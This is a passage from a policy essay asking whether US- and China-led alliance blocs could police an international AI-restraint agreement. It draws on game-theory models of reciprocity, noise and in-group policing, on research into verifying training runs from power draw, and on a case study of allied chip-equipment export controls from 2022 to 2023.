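# Alliance blocs in AI restraint: can two bloc leaders stand in for many states?

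## Why the number of states matters when violations are hard to see

In a restraint agreement, states limit their own AI development on condition that others do the same. These agreements so far exist only as proposals. Their supporters think that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and that no government will hold back its own companies while a rival's companies continue. The proposals usually limit training, the computation that produces a new AI model, and let states keep running the models they already have. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a scheme in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather their AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards and let other states check all of this.

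An agreement to restrain AI gets harder to keep as more states join it and as cheating gets harder to see. One proposed remedy is to group the states into two blocs, with the United States answering for its allies and China for its own, so that the agreement would in effect be between two players. Whether this would make the agreement easier to keep depends on what makes rivals keep an agreement.

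### Keeping a promise with no court above it

No authority above states can make them keep their word. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asks why they often cooperate anyway. Much of the answer is reciprocity: each side complies because it expects the other to meet cheating with cheating. For this threat to work, a state must be able to tell whether the other side has complied, which Oye calls recognition, and to respond in kind if it has not, which he calls control. Recognition can fail when states disagree about what counts as a violation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the terms of détente. Control can fail when a government's own arms makers or ministries will not let it switch policy as reciprocity requires.

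*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to a pause in AI development between two countries. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone advances in secret and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, yet both prefer pausing together to racing. If monitoring reveals the cheating in time, the compliant country restarts its own programme, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheater also ends up with 1.0. With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

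"In time" here means within the response window, the time a state has to act after a rival begins a secret advance and before that advance becomes decisive. In the example, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years, because computing capacity keeps growing while the frontier stands still. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and after about month 19 the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause.

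Gan also assumes that every finding of a violation is true. If a finding can be wrong, the threat that holds the agreement together can also end it. Even when nobody has cheated, a country that restarts because of a mistaken finding drops both sides from 2.5 to 1.0.

### False alarms and missed violations

Noise is error in what states see of each other's conduct. It can be a false alarm, which is a sign of violation by a state that has complied, or a missed violation, which is cheating that produces no sign or one that nobody notices.

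Electricity use is an example of both. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this rhythm at a meter outside the operator's control. On simulated power data, it flagged at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But other work may have a similar rhythm. A data centre running a finished model on a large batch of test questions also repeats synchronised steps, so the detector could flag an owner who is complying fully.

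Inspectors can also cause false alarms themselves. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method on a single real chip, recording what permitted work looks like and then flagging anything that departs from the recording. When the recording covered the chip generating text but not sitting idle, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. An error this frequent is easy to notice, and inspectors can fix it by completing the recording. The batch of test questions is harder to handle diplomatically, because a cheat would offer the same explanation as an innocent party.

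Kimpson and colleagues found that 13 percent of the best-hidden training runs in their simulation were still unflagged after a full day. In a small-scale test, hiding a run took about 93 percent more computation for the same result, which a determined government might accept. These findings also assume that the building has a meter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. They also count hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips with no known owner, some of which could be at undeclared sites.

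Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. To reduce both, a verifier needs better information, which mostly means better access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that a well-resourced state could make it difficult to tell chip activities apart by power use, but thought that physical inspection could often make up for weak technology. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) later took measurements for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work larger than a machine's entire declared capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to about 6 percent of that capacity in the best case. Who has access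 to whose data centres therefore matters a good deal for any scheme that relies on an ally to do the monitoring.

### What more players do to reciprocity

Restraint is harder with many states partly because there are more interests to reconcile and more conduct to watch and predict. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, where two governments had to find a way out, with the summer of 1914, where it was hard even to establish whose agreement mattered. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own agencies or cannot tell compliance from cheating. Each additional state with data centres is also another source of false alarms.

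Violators are also harder to identify when more states are involved. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in the concluding essay of the 1985 symposium that Oye introduced, argued that reciprocity works only if states can identify the violator, can aim their retaliation at it and have enough reason to retaliate. Identification is easy between two states, because if one has not cheated, the other has. It can be very hard among twenty, since a hidden data centre might stand in one country, use chips smuggled through another and train a model for a company based in a third.

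Punishing only the violator is no easier. Oye imagines a prisoner's dilemma with twenty prisoners, where one confession convicts everybody. Threatening to answer one confession with another then threatens the loyal prisoners as well as the disloyal, and cooperation may collapse. Restarting AI development in response to a violation would likewise endanger every state that has kept its word. Milder measures, such as cutting off trade, can be better targeted, but the state that imposes them bears the burden while all the others share the benefit, so each state has a reason to leave the job to someone else.

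It is a standard result in game theory, however, that players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, provided they can see what the others do. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible if the amount of information that monitoring can carry, divided by the number of players, is much smaller than the discount rate, the rate at which players mark down future gains. The theorem covers noise that affects each player independently, so it fits a badly calibrated meter better than a flaw in a detector that every state uses. Still, it suggests why the number of states matters more when monitoring is noisy, since a fixed stock of inspectors and satellites provides less information about each state when it has to cover more of them.

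### Letting a leader answer for its allies

Oye is wary of the obvious response, which is to have fewer players. Smaller deals usually bring smaller gains, and the states left outside may work to undermine them. Sometimes exclusion does not work at all. A government can open its market to one partner and ignore the rest, but an embargo on a critical technology fails as soon as one supplier breaks it. AI restraint looks much more like the embargo. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous system threatens everyone wherever it is built, so the two strongest powers cannot simply pause together and disregard the others.

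The bloc proposal is meant to limit the number of negotiators while still including other states. A bloc is a group of states whose leader monitors and disciplines the other members and answers for them to outsiders. Barnett thinks an American-Chinese agreement could plausibly work this way, with each power bringing in its allies, as long as AI development does not spread to many more countries and most states remain clearly aligned with one side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a coalition led by the two powers, on the ground that an agreement with fewer parties can respond faster.

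Barnett gives the idea only a few lines. A fuller case would start with the leader's better access to its allies. It may share intelligence with them, station troops on their soil and be home to the companies that supply their chips, while the rival has none of these ties. The leader should therefore misjudge its allies' compliance less often than the rival would. It can also punish an ally without ending the agreement, by withholding chips, technology or military help. And because the rival will blame the leader for whatever its allies do, the leader has an incentive to take on the burden of punishing them, which no state has in a group of equals.

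Suppose a meter in the data centre of an American ally shows a pattern that looks like training. Without blocs, China has to judge a foreign company's records in a country where it has little access, or treat the agreement as broken. With blocs, China raises the matter with the United States, and American officials visit the site. If they find a batch of test questions, they pass the evidence to China. If they find a forbidden training run, they make the ally stop it and show China that it has stopped. In either case, China need not restart its own programme. Political scientists call this in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own violators and the other group does not retaliate.

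A bloc leader has three jobs, and it can do one well and another badly. Monitoring means finding out what its allies are doing. Disciplining means making sure a violation leaves the violator worse off. Answering for allies means taking the rival's complaints, giving the rival evidence it can check, and accepting the blame if a violation continues. A leader with excellent information may still prefer shielding, which means hiding or excusing an ally's real violation. Or it may punish the ally so discreetly that the rival never learns of it and retaliates anyway.

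A bloc also doesn't reduce the amount of conduct that must be monitored, since the same data centres remain in the same countries. The leader takes over the monitoring, and the rival must also judge whether the leader is honest. Oye's example of retaliation that spread, the alliance system of 1914, raises a difficulty for the proposal because Europe's states were already grouped, and an attack on one member was treated as an attack on the whole group. Grouping states helps only if the leader's policing of its members replaces retaliation against the whole group.

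### What a bloc is not

Allies ordinarily promise to defend one another. That promise does not oblige the strongest ally to police the others' laboratories, let alone accept blame for them from an adversary, and loyalty may well lead it to shield them. Allies can even develop AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an American-led partnership of governments and companies that would build frontier AI while chip restrictions kept China from competing at the cutting edge. The paper acknowledges that adversaries could feel threatened and suggests verifiable commitments to reassure them. The partnership would become a bloc in the sense used here only if the United States also agreed to answer to China for what its partners did.

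A club with entry conditions gives states that accept its rules something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, and withdraws it if they break the rules. But no member is responsible for another's compliance. Once the club expels a violator, the rival has to deal directly with one more state.

Under a treaty with a central inspectorate, one body checks every state, and each state answers for itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. This arrangement can reduce noise without changing the number of players. Blocs could use it too, since inspectors whom both leaders trust could supply the evidence that one leader shows the other.

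### Four questions for any bloc

Whether a particular bloc could do what the proposal asks of it, in the past or now, turns on four questions.

1. **Does the leader see its allies better than the rival does?** If it does not, sending complaints through the leader adds delay and no information.
2. **Will it punish them?** An ally may be valuable for its bases, its factories or its votes, and the leader may decide that a violation is cheaper to tolerate than a quarrel.
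3. **Can the rival see that it did?** The rival needs evidence that it can check for itself, and it needs it before the response window closes.
4. **Does the bloc hold together?** A leader has little hold over a member that can get chips and protection elsewhere. If members drift away, the rival is back to dealing with many separate states, perhaps without ever having built direct channels to them.

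## A model of two groups that police their own members

The case for blocs depends on a rival leaving a violation alone because it expects the violator's own side to deal with it. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) built a mathematical model that shows when that expectation is reasonable. They studied ethnic groups, among which peace is far more common than large-scale violence, even though individual members often quarrel with and cheat each other. Fearon and Laitin wanted to know what usually keeps a dispute between two individuals from growing into a conflict between their groups.

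### The set-up

The model has two groups of equal size. In every period, each person meets one other person at random, usually from their own group and occasionally from the other. The pair then plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets more than 1 and the victim gets less than 0. A pairing could stand for a sale or a loan between two people who do not expect to deal with each other regularly.

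Since the two may never meet again, a victim cannot rely on being able to punish the cheat in person. Someone else has to do it, and whether anyone can depends on what people know about one another. Members of the same group know one another and hear how each has behaved. A member of group A can see that a stranger belongs to group B, but cannot tell which member it is or how that person has behaved before. If the stranger cheats, A's members know only that someone in B did it.

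Fearon and Laitin look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. They find that essentially two equilibria, group-wide retaliation and in-group policing, can sustain cooperation between the groups.

### Retaliating against everyone, or leaving it to the culprit's group

Under group-wide retaliation, which Fearon and Laitin call the "spiral" equilibrium, members of the two groups cooperate until someone cheats a member of the other group. After that, members of each group cheat everyone they meet from the other. Once people expect this, they have good reason to join in, because anyone who cooperates with a person about to cheat loses more. The fear of losing all cooperation with the other group keeps individuals honest, and if the threat works perfectly, the retaliation never happens.

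Under in-group policing, A's members ignore the offence and go on cooperating with every B, even the culprit, because they expect B's members to find and punish the culprit. B's members might, for instance, refuse to cooperate with that person for several periods. If a member of A took revenge on the next stranger from B, that would also be cheating the other group, and A's own members would punish it.

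A person's own group can usually punish them more harshly than the other group can. In one of Fearon and Laitin's examples, each group has 2,000 people and there are 100 cross-group pairings a period, so each person has a 5 percent chance of being paired with someone from the other group. A person loses 0.05 a period on average if the other group stops cooperating with them, and 0.95 if their own group does. If cheating brings in an extra 0.2, the other group would have to retaliate for at least four periods to cancel the gain, and longer if people care less about the future than the present. A single period of ostracism by the cheater's own group would more than cancel it.

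The comparison would have a different result for two groups that dealt with each other constantly. For a bloc, the comparison implies that policing by the leader is the stronger deterrent if an ally has more to lose by angering its leader than by angering the rival.

Punishment is easier in the model than between states. In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate is always the better move in a single encounter, so the punisher loses nothing at the time by ostracising a neighbour. A government that withholds chips from an ally, however, loses the sale and some goodwill. A bloc leader therefore needs an additional reason to punish, unlike the villagers in Fearon and Laitin's model.

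### What errors do to each arrangement

If nobody makes mistakes, nobody cheats under either policing or retaliation, and everybody gets a payoff of 1. Fearon and Laitin then let each move go wrong with a small probability, so that a person who meant to cooperate seems to have cheated. With 2,000 people in each group, 100 cross-group pairings and an error rate of 0.001, the average payoff is 0.9997 under policing and 0.976 under retaliation.

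The difference looks small because the two groups rarely meet in this example. Even if every cross-group meeting failed in every period, the average payoff would still be 0.95, so a fall to 0.976 means that the groups lose nearly half of the cooperation they could have had with each other. The 100 pairings involve 200 moves, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent a period. One such error stops cooperation between the groups under retaliation, whereas under policing one person is ostracized for a while and everyone else keeps cooperating.

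At an error rate of 0.01, group-wide retaliation is no longer an equilibrium, because errors alone have about an 87 percent chance of causing a breakdown each period. Cheating on purpose raises that chance only to 100 percent, so most of the punishment would have come anyway and the threat no longer deters. More contact has the same effect as more error. With 1,000 cross-group pairings and the lower error rate of 0.001, the chance of a breakdown is 86 percent each period, so this kind of threat works least well between groups that trade a great deal with each other.

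One remedy is to retaliate only when several offences occur in the same period. The table applies this rule to the case with 100 pairings and an error rate of 0.001. The middle column gives the chance that errors alone set off retaliation, and the last column shows how much one deliberate cheat adds to that chance.

| Offences needed to set off retaliation | Chance of retaliation when nobody cheats | Added by one deliberate cheat |
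|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82 percentage points |
| 2 | 1.7% | 16 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6 percentage points |

Raising the threshold from one offence to two prevents about nine in ten false breakdowns. It also makes a cheat only a fifth as likely to trigger retaliation, because the cheat now matters only if somebody else's move has gone wrong in the same period. To deter as well as before, retaliation would have to be about five times as harsh, but a group can withhold only 5 percent of the other side's encounters, which leaves little room to increase it. Retaliation could last longer, but people discount distant losses, and longer conflicts cancel much of the benefit of having fewer breakdowns. With 1,000 pairings, retaliating only after five offences would cut the chance of a false breakdown from 86 percent to about 5 percent, but one deliberate cheat would then make the difference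 only about 9 percent of the time.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter had analysed the same dilemma in 1984, in a model of cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less to keep the price up, but they cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a member cheats but also if demand is weak. In the model, the firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a set trigger, and go back to restraint after a fixed time. Nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and the firms can work this out. They fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, each would start to overproduce.

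A restraint agreement that depends on retaliation has this problem too. Even if China knew that most alarms about American allies were false, it could not ignore them, because the allies would then have less reason to comply. In-group policing can avoid this problem because someone with better information investigates each alarm before anyone retaliates.

### When a group would rather not punish

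In-group policing has its own weakness. When B's members ostracise a culprit, they give up cooperation among themselves for the sake of an outsider they may never meet, so they might all prefer to leave the culprit unpunished. If A's members cannot see what happens inside B, they will not find out that the culprit went unpunished until they have suffered many more offences.

Fearon and Laitin reply that B can punish its offenders in public, and that the other group can threaten to retaliate if it sees no punishment. B's members then have a reason to punish, since they would all suffer if cooperation between the groups ended. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that in-group policing still relies on the threat of group-wide retaliation. The other group would now retaliate if B failed to punish an offence, rather than in response to the offence itself.

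Noise can therefore return at the later stage, because A may miss a punishment that took place or mistake a real one for a show. If A and B miss one punishment in ten in the example with 100 pairings, the chance of a breakdown through error is about 2 percent a period. That is much lower than 18 percent, but no longer the near-perfect result that Fearon and Laitin report for policing.

### States are not strangers

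The model fits restraint agreements badly in one respect. Its members cannot tell the individuals of the other group apart, so they must either retaliate against everyone or leave the matter to the culprit's own group. States can tell each other apart, so if an undeclared data centre turns up in the Netherlands, China can complain to the Dutch government and limit its response to Dutch companies. The natural alternative to a bloc is therefore an agreement in which each state answers for itself, and Fearon and Laitin's figures do not show that policing by blocs would work better.

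A medieval trader who sold on credit to someone from another city had no impartial court to turn to if the buyer failed to pay. Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, describes how cities across Europe managed without one through what he calls the community responsibility system. The creditor's city held the debtor's whole community liable, and that community then recovered the money from the debtor. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, explains that this worked because people could easily tell a trader's city from his dress, speech and choice of inn, and because each city was small enough to know and control its own members. Individual responsibility replaced the system in the late thirteenth century. This history suggests that communal liability is useful where outsiders can recognise a group more easily than a person, and that it may not last when that changes.

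The remaining argument for blocs is narrower and rests on three situations. First, the rival may know which country a suspicious signal comes from but be unable to tell whether it indicates a violation, as when a data centre's power use resembles training. Second, the rival may know which country broke the agreement but have nothing that country wants from it. Third, the rival's only strong response may be to restart its own AI programme, which cannot be aimed at one country. In this third case, the agreement depends on retaliation against the whole group, whatever its text says, and the model applies rather well.

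### Twenty states in two blocs

An invented example shows how much a bloc could contribute. Twenty states have signed a restraint agreement, and all of them comply. Each state independently has a 2 percent chance per year of setting off a false alarm, and one unexplained alarm ends the agreement. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, so if nobody explains the alarms, the agreement would last about three years on average.

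If the twenty states form two blocs of ten, with one state in each answering for every member, the chance of a false alarm is still 33 percent, because the same twenty states give off the same misleading signals. Grouping them can even do harm, because a rival that would otherwise have cut off trade with one suspect may suspend its promises to all ten.

The risk of a mistaken breakdown falls only if the leaders can explain false alarms. Suppose they find out what caused 80 percent of them and convince the other side. Each state's annual chance of an unexplained false alarm drops from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and the chance of at least one among the twenty states falls to 7.7 percent. The agreement would then break down by mistake about once in 13 years instead of once in three.

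This assumes that the leaders can also clear themselves, which is doubtful. If an alarm concerned an American data centre, the American government would be vouching for itself. The table shows the yearly chance of an unexplained false alarm with and without this assumption.

| Share of false alarms that leaders clear | Leaders can clear any member of their bloc, themselves included | Leaders can clear only their allies |
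|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Half | 18% | 20% |
| 80 percent | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| 95 percent | 2.0% | 5.7% |

If the leaders cannot clear themselves, their own alarms set a floor of about 4 percent, however well they police everyone else. The floor would be higher if the leaders had more data centres than their allies and so set off more alarms than a typical member. Fearon and Laitin's model does not have this gap because it has no leaders, and all the other members can punish any member. A bloc leader's allies may be unable or unwilling to discipline it.

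Clearing an alarm also helps only if it happens within the response window. If the window is six months, a leader that needs eight months to negotiate access to an ally's laboratory and hand over its findings will be too late.

The calculation also depends on the alarms being independent. If they all came from a single fault in a detector that every state used, the chance of trouble in a year would be 2 percent, with or without blocs, but all twenty states would come under suspicion on the same day. Leaders with good access to their allies could give only limited help. Engineers from both sides would have to examine the detector, which they could do without blocs.

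### How shielding weakens deterrence

A leader that can dismiss false alarms about an ally can also shield that ally by dismissing true ones. Shielding is tempting because a quarrel with the ally hurts the leader right away, while the harm to the agreement is uncertain and falls partly on others. In documented cases from the history of nuclear weapons, governments hid an ally's conduct.

Suppose that a state gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 if it is caught and punished. With a 50 percent chance of punishment, the expected loss is 1.5, which is more than the gain. If shielding cuts the chance to 30 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.9 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Punishment stops deterring cheating once its chance falls below one in three. A leader that finds half of all violations would therefore remove the deterrent by hiding slightly more than a third of those it finds. This could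 happen without the leader ever deciding to let its allies cheat, if it made a few exceptions for the allies that matter most to it.

Shielding also makes the leader's honest reports less credible. If 50 of 100 alarms are false and 50 come from real violations, a leader that never shields clears only the 50 false ones, and the rival can safely believe it each time. If the leader covers up half of the real violations, it clears 75 alarms, a third of them wrongly. If it covers up all of the violations, it clears all 100 alarms, half of them wrongly, and the rival learns nothing from its reports. The rival then has to treat alarms about innocent and guilty allies alike, and the false-alarm rate returns to what it was without blocs.

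Evidence that the rival can check matters more here than the leader's reputation for honesty. An honest leader and one shielding an ally would both say that the ally's data centre had been running a batch of test questions, but only the honest leader could reliably produce logs that gave the same results when Chinese engineers re-ran them.

### What to blame a leader for

The hope that a leader will police its allies if the rival blames it for what they do rests on a more general argument that the legal scholar Daryl Levinson made in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). An outsider may penalize a group without thinking all its members are guilty, because they are well placed to find the wrongdoer and stop the wrong, and the penalty gives them a reason to do so. The outsider in effect delegates policing to people who can do it more easily. In a bloc, most of the liability falls on the leader, which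 makes sense if the leader has most of the information and influence.

*Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* uses ancient penalties to test whether governments punish groups to make them police their own members. It finds that the Athenians regarded such penalties mainly as a means to an end, but that delegated policing accounts for only a small part of the cases. Modern states may have mixed motives too. China could hold the United States liable for its allies in the hope of better policing, or because constant American inspections would strain the alliances. An ally that suspected the second motive would be less willing to open its laboratories.

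Group liability also has drawbacks. According to *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), the few articles on the subject mostly ignore them and praise group liability for making members watch each other and give up the culprit. One drawback is that the innocent suffer. In *Collective sanctions widely realized*, a press article that quotes Levinson, the law professor George Fletcher objects that even if a tribe has a duty to help the government, it does not follow that the government may threaten to destroy the tribe to make it help. In a bloc, an ally that complies but still shares the penalty for another member's cheating gets little in return for complying, and may conclude that it would do better outside the bloc.

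Another difficulty is that a leader may hide its allies' violations if it is penalized for those it reports, even though the liability is meant to encourage policing. Suppose that the American government discovers a violation by an ally. It would lose 1 from a quarrel with the ally, or 4 if it hid the violation and China found out. If it puts the chance of exposure at 30 percent, hiding the violation has an expected loss of 1.2, so it prefers to punish the ally and tell China. But if China also imposes a penalty of 1 for every violation that the United States reports, the loss from reporting rises to 2 while the expected loss from hiding is still 1.2, so the government prefers to hide the violation. It might also prefer not to look very hard for violations in the first place.

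In-group policing, as Fearon and Laitin describe it, avoids this. The victim's group ignores the offence and reacts only if the culprit's group fails to punish it. A restraint agreement could adopt the same rule by heavily penalising a leader that concealed a violation but not one that reported and stopped it. The rule would be hard to follow after a serious violation. In the model, an offence harms its victim in only one encounter, which is easy to overlook if the culprit's own group punishes it. A secret training run might give the violator a lasting advantage, and China could hardly ignore that just because Washington had fined the company responsible. The violator would also have to give up its gains, probably by deleting the model and letting the other side confirm the deletion.

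### Two layers of monitoring

Economists and political scientists have asked more generally when a layered organisation monitors better than a single centre or a group of equals. Dixit's answer draws on the diamond trade, where dealers hand over valuable stones largely on trust. In the early 2000s the World Federation of Diamond Bourses had twenty member exchanges, and the one in New York had about 2,000 traders. Each exchange settled its own disputes, and if a trader refused to pay an arbitration award, the federation sent the trader's name and photograph to the clubroom of every other exchange.

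Dixit models such a market as a circle of traders. The length of the circle is *C*, there are *D* trades for each unit of length, and the cost of monitoring a trade rises in proportion to its distance from the monitor, at a rate φ. Distance can be cultural or social as well as geographic. A single monitor for the whole market costs φ*DC*²/4. If *M* local monitors divide the circle among themselves, and each exchanges messages with a coordinator at a cost of ψ*C*, the total is

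φ*DC*²/(4*M*) + ψ*MC*.

Adding local monitors reduces the cost of monitoring but increases the cost of messages. With the best choice of *M*, the total cost is √(φψ*D*) × *C*^(3/2). Doubling the length of the circle multiplies the cost of a single monitor by four and the cost of the two-tier system by about 2.8. The two-tier system is cheaper when φ*DC* is more than 16 times ψ, that is, when the market is large, or when it is hard to watch people from far away and easy to pass on what one has learned.

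AI restraint seems to meet the condition about distance, because a leader has better access to its own allies. It is less clear that it meets the condition about messages. In Dixit's model, sending a message takes little effort because it is short, usually no more than an assurance that all is well, and because nobody has reason to doubt it. He assumes that monitoring is perfectly accurate and leaves the monitors' honesty out of the mathematics. Between rivals, most of the effort would go into proving that the message is true.

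Dixit acknowledges this problem at the end of the article, noting that what counts as cheating is often debatable and that a local monitor may favour a local in a dispute with a foreigner. He suggests that a foreign observer could attend each country's arbitration proceedings, and adds that more elaborate appeals may be necessary. With blocs, a Chinese official would sit in while American inspectors questioned an ally, and an American official would do the same when Chinese inspectors questioned one of China's allies. This would reduce shielding but show a rival some of the ally's technology, which the ally and its companies would probably resist.

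Another theoretical result supports blocs less directly than it appears to. *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. Reciprocity among equals works well as long as everybody can tell exactly how individual choices affect what the group receives. When they are uncertain about this, reciprocity quickly loses its value, and a central authority that rewards and punishes individuals becomes relatively better. A mixed structure, with reciprocity inside small units and such a central authority, is more stable than reciprocity alone and often produces more cooperation than the central authority alone.

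The bloc proposal reverses this structure. Bendor and Mookherjee put reciprocity at the bottom and authority at the top, whereas in the bloc proposal each leader disciplines its own allies, and the two leaders, with nobody above them, rely on reciprocity. Bendor and Mookherjee's result gives some reason to think that a leader can keep its bloc in order better than the allies could by watching one another, but no reason to think that relations between the leaders will withstand noise. If anything, their finding that reciprocity loses its value under uncertainty would apply to the leaders themselves, although with only two players, each at least knows whom to suspect.

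Schwartz and Tomz (1997), in *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, later found a mathematical error in the original model. Bendor and Mookherjee had overlooked that a central authority can identify and replace members who perform poorly, improving the group over time. The correction strengthens the case for centralised monitoring and enforcement, since a central authority can sometimes do better than equals whose own arrangements work perfectly. But this advantage does not carry over to alliances, because a bloc leader cannot replace a country the way a headquarters can replace a worker. If the United States expelled an ally from its bloc, that country's data centres would remain, with nobody answering for them.

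### A ceiling for the whole bloc

Blocs could also reduce noise without their leaders having to investigate members. Under a bloc ceiling, the agreement limits a group's total and the members divide it among themselves, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did with tanks and other heavy weapons in a 1990 treaty. An AI agreement might limit computing power. Some of the measurement errors cancel out when the members' figures are added together.

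If ten states have equal amounts of computing power and outsiders can measure each one with a typical error of 10 percent, independent errors will partly cancel. The typical error on the total is then 10 percent divided by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 percent, so a single ceiling for the group can cause fewer false alarms than ten separate ones. With ten ceilings and an alarm whenever a state appears to be 20 percent over, a group exactly at its limits has about a 21 percent chance of at least one false alarm at each measurement. With one ceiling, the alarm could be set at only 6.3 percent over, and the chance of a false alarm at each measurement would be about 2 percent.

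Errors that the states have in common do not cancel when their chip counts are added. If analysts estimate chip numbers from the size of cooling equipment and assume 10 percent too much cooling per chip, every state's count will be off in the same direction by about 10 percent, and so will the total. In practice, the estimates would contain both shared and independent errors. If a typical error of 10 percent for one state consists of a shared part of 8 percent and an independent part of 6 percent (the parts combine as squares, so 64 and 36 make 100), the error on the total for ten states is 8.2 percent, only a little less than for one state.

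For the errors to cancel, members must also be of similar size. If one state had three quarters of the bloc's computing power and nine others shared the rest equally, fully independent errors of 10 percent for each member would still leave an error of about 7.5 percent on the total, nearly all of it from the largest member. A bloc that included the United States or China could well be this uneven.

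A smaller percentage error on a bloc's total can also be a larger amount of computing power. In the example with ten equal states, an error of 3.2 percent on the total equals 32 percent of one member's computing power, compared with 10 percent when inspectors measure that member alone. This may not matter much for tanks, since a few hundred extra spread over an alliance do not decide a war. But a forbidden training run needs a certain amount of computation in one place or a few connected places, and one member could have enough to spare for such a run while the bloc stayed within its measured total. A bloc ceiling would therefore need a separate limit on each member's computing power or on the size of any single training run, and inspectors would have to check that limit state by state.

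## How Dutch and Japanese chip equipment controls were aligned with American ones, 2022 to 2025

No two blocs have yet exchanged promises about AI. The closest recent test of a bloc leader is the American effort to stop China from buying the machines that make advanced chips. The United States restricted its own companies' sales in October 2022, then spent more than two years getting the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls with its own. It had to learn what its allies were selling, persuade them to sell less and deal with China's reaction, so the episode is good evidence on whether a leader can align its allies. It is not evidence on whether two blocs can keep a bargain, because China and the three governments had made no promises to each other.

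### Three countries and their machines

Lithography is the step in which a chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer circuits. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older generation, and the more capable ones use 193-nanometre light. The best of these, immersion machines, sharpen the image by passing the light through a layer of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

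China has never been able to buy one. In July 2019 the American government persuaded the Dutch to cancel a licence for a sale to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processor chips, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

The dispute since then has been about DUV. A factory can print finer lines than a DUV machine normally allows by exposing the same layer two to four times. SMIC used this method, without any EUV machines, to make the 7-nanometre chips it sold in 2022. (The figure names a generation of chips, and smaller means more advanced.) The method is expensive. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese factory needs one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as a factory with EUV. It also estimates that SMIC's next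 process, at 5 nanometres, costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, with as few as 20 percent of the chips working. SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted these costs, though most companies would not.

Five companies sell 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Three of them, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are American. They make machines that add layers of material to a wafer, etch patterns into it and inspect the result. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron competes with all three. The fifth company, ASML, is Dutch and has about 83 percent of the lithography market, where its only significant competitors are the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

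The United States could not keep this equipment from China for long by itself. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (March 2023) estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. American companies would then have lost a large market to foreign competitors. This is the kind of embargo Oye had in mind, which fails as soon as one supplier breaks it.

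### From the American rules to the Dutch and Japanese ones

The American controls of 7 October 2022 aimed to stop Chinese companies from making processor chips of roughly 16 nanometres or below, and similarly advanced memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required licences for eleven types of equipment needed only to make advanced chips, and for Americans who helped Chinese factories make such chips. The United States had consulted its allies but acted before them. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs that it refused to bear itself.

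On 27 January 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Diplomat (2023) reported that the White House spokesman, John Kirby, declined to say whether there was a deal. The governments had reached one but did not publish it, and officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word because some details were still open. CSIS concluded from its interviews and the American rules that the two allies had agreed not to supply China with replacements for the American machines it could no longer buy, and to restrict their own advanced lithography, probably including immersion DUV. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) reported that each country would draft its own measures instead of copying the American ones.

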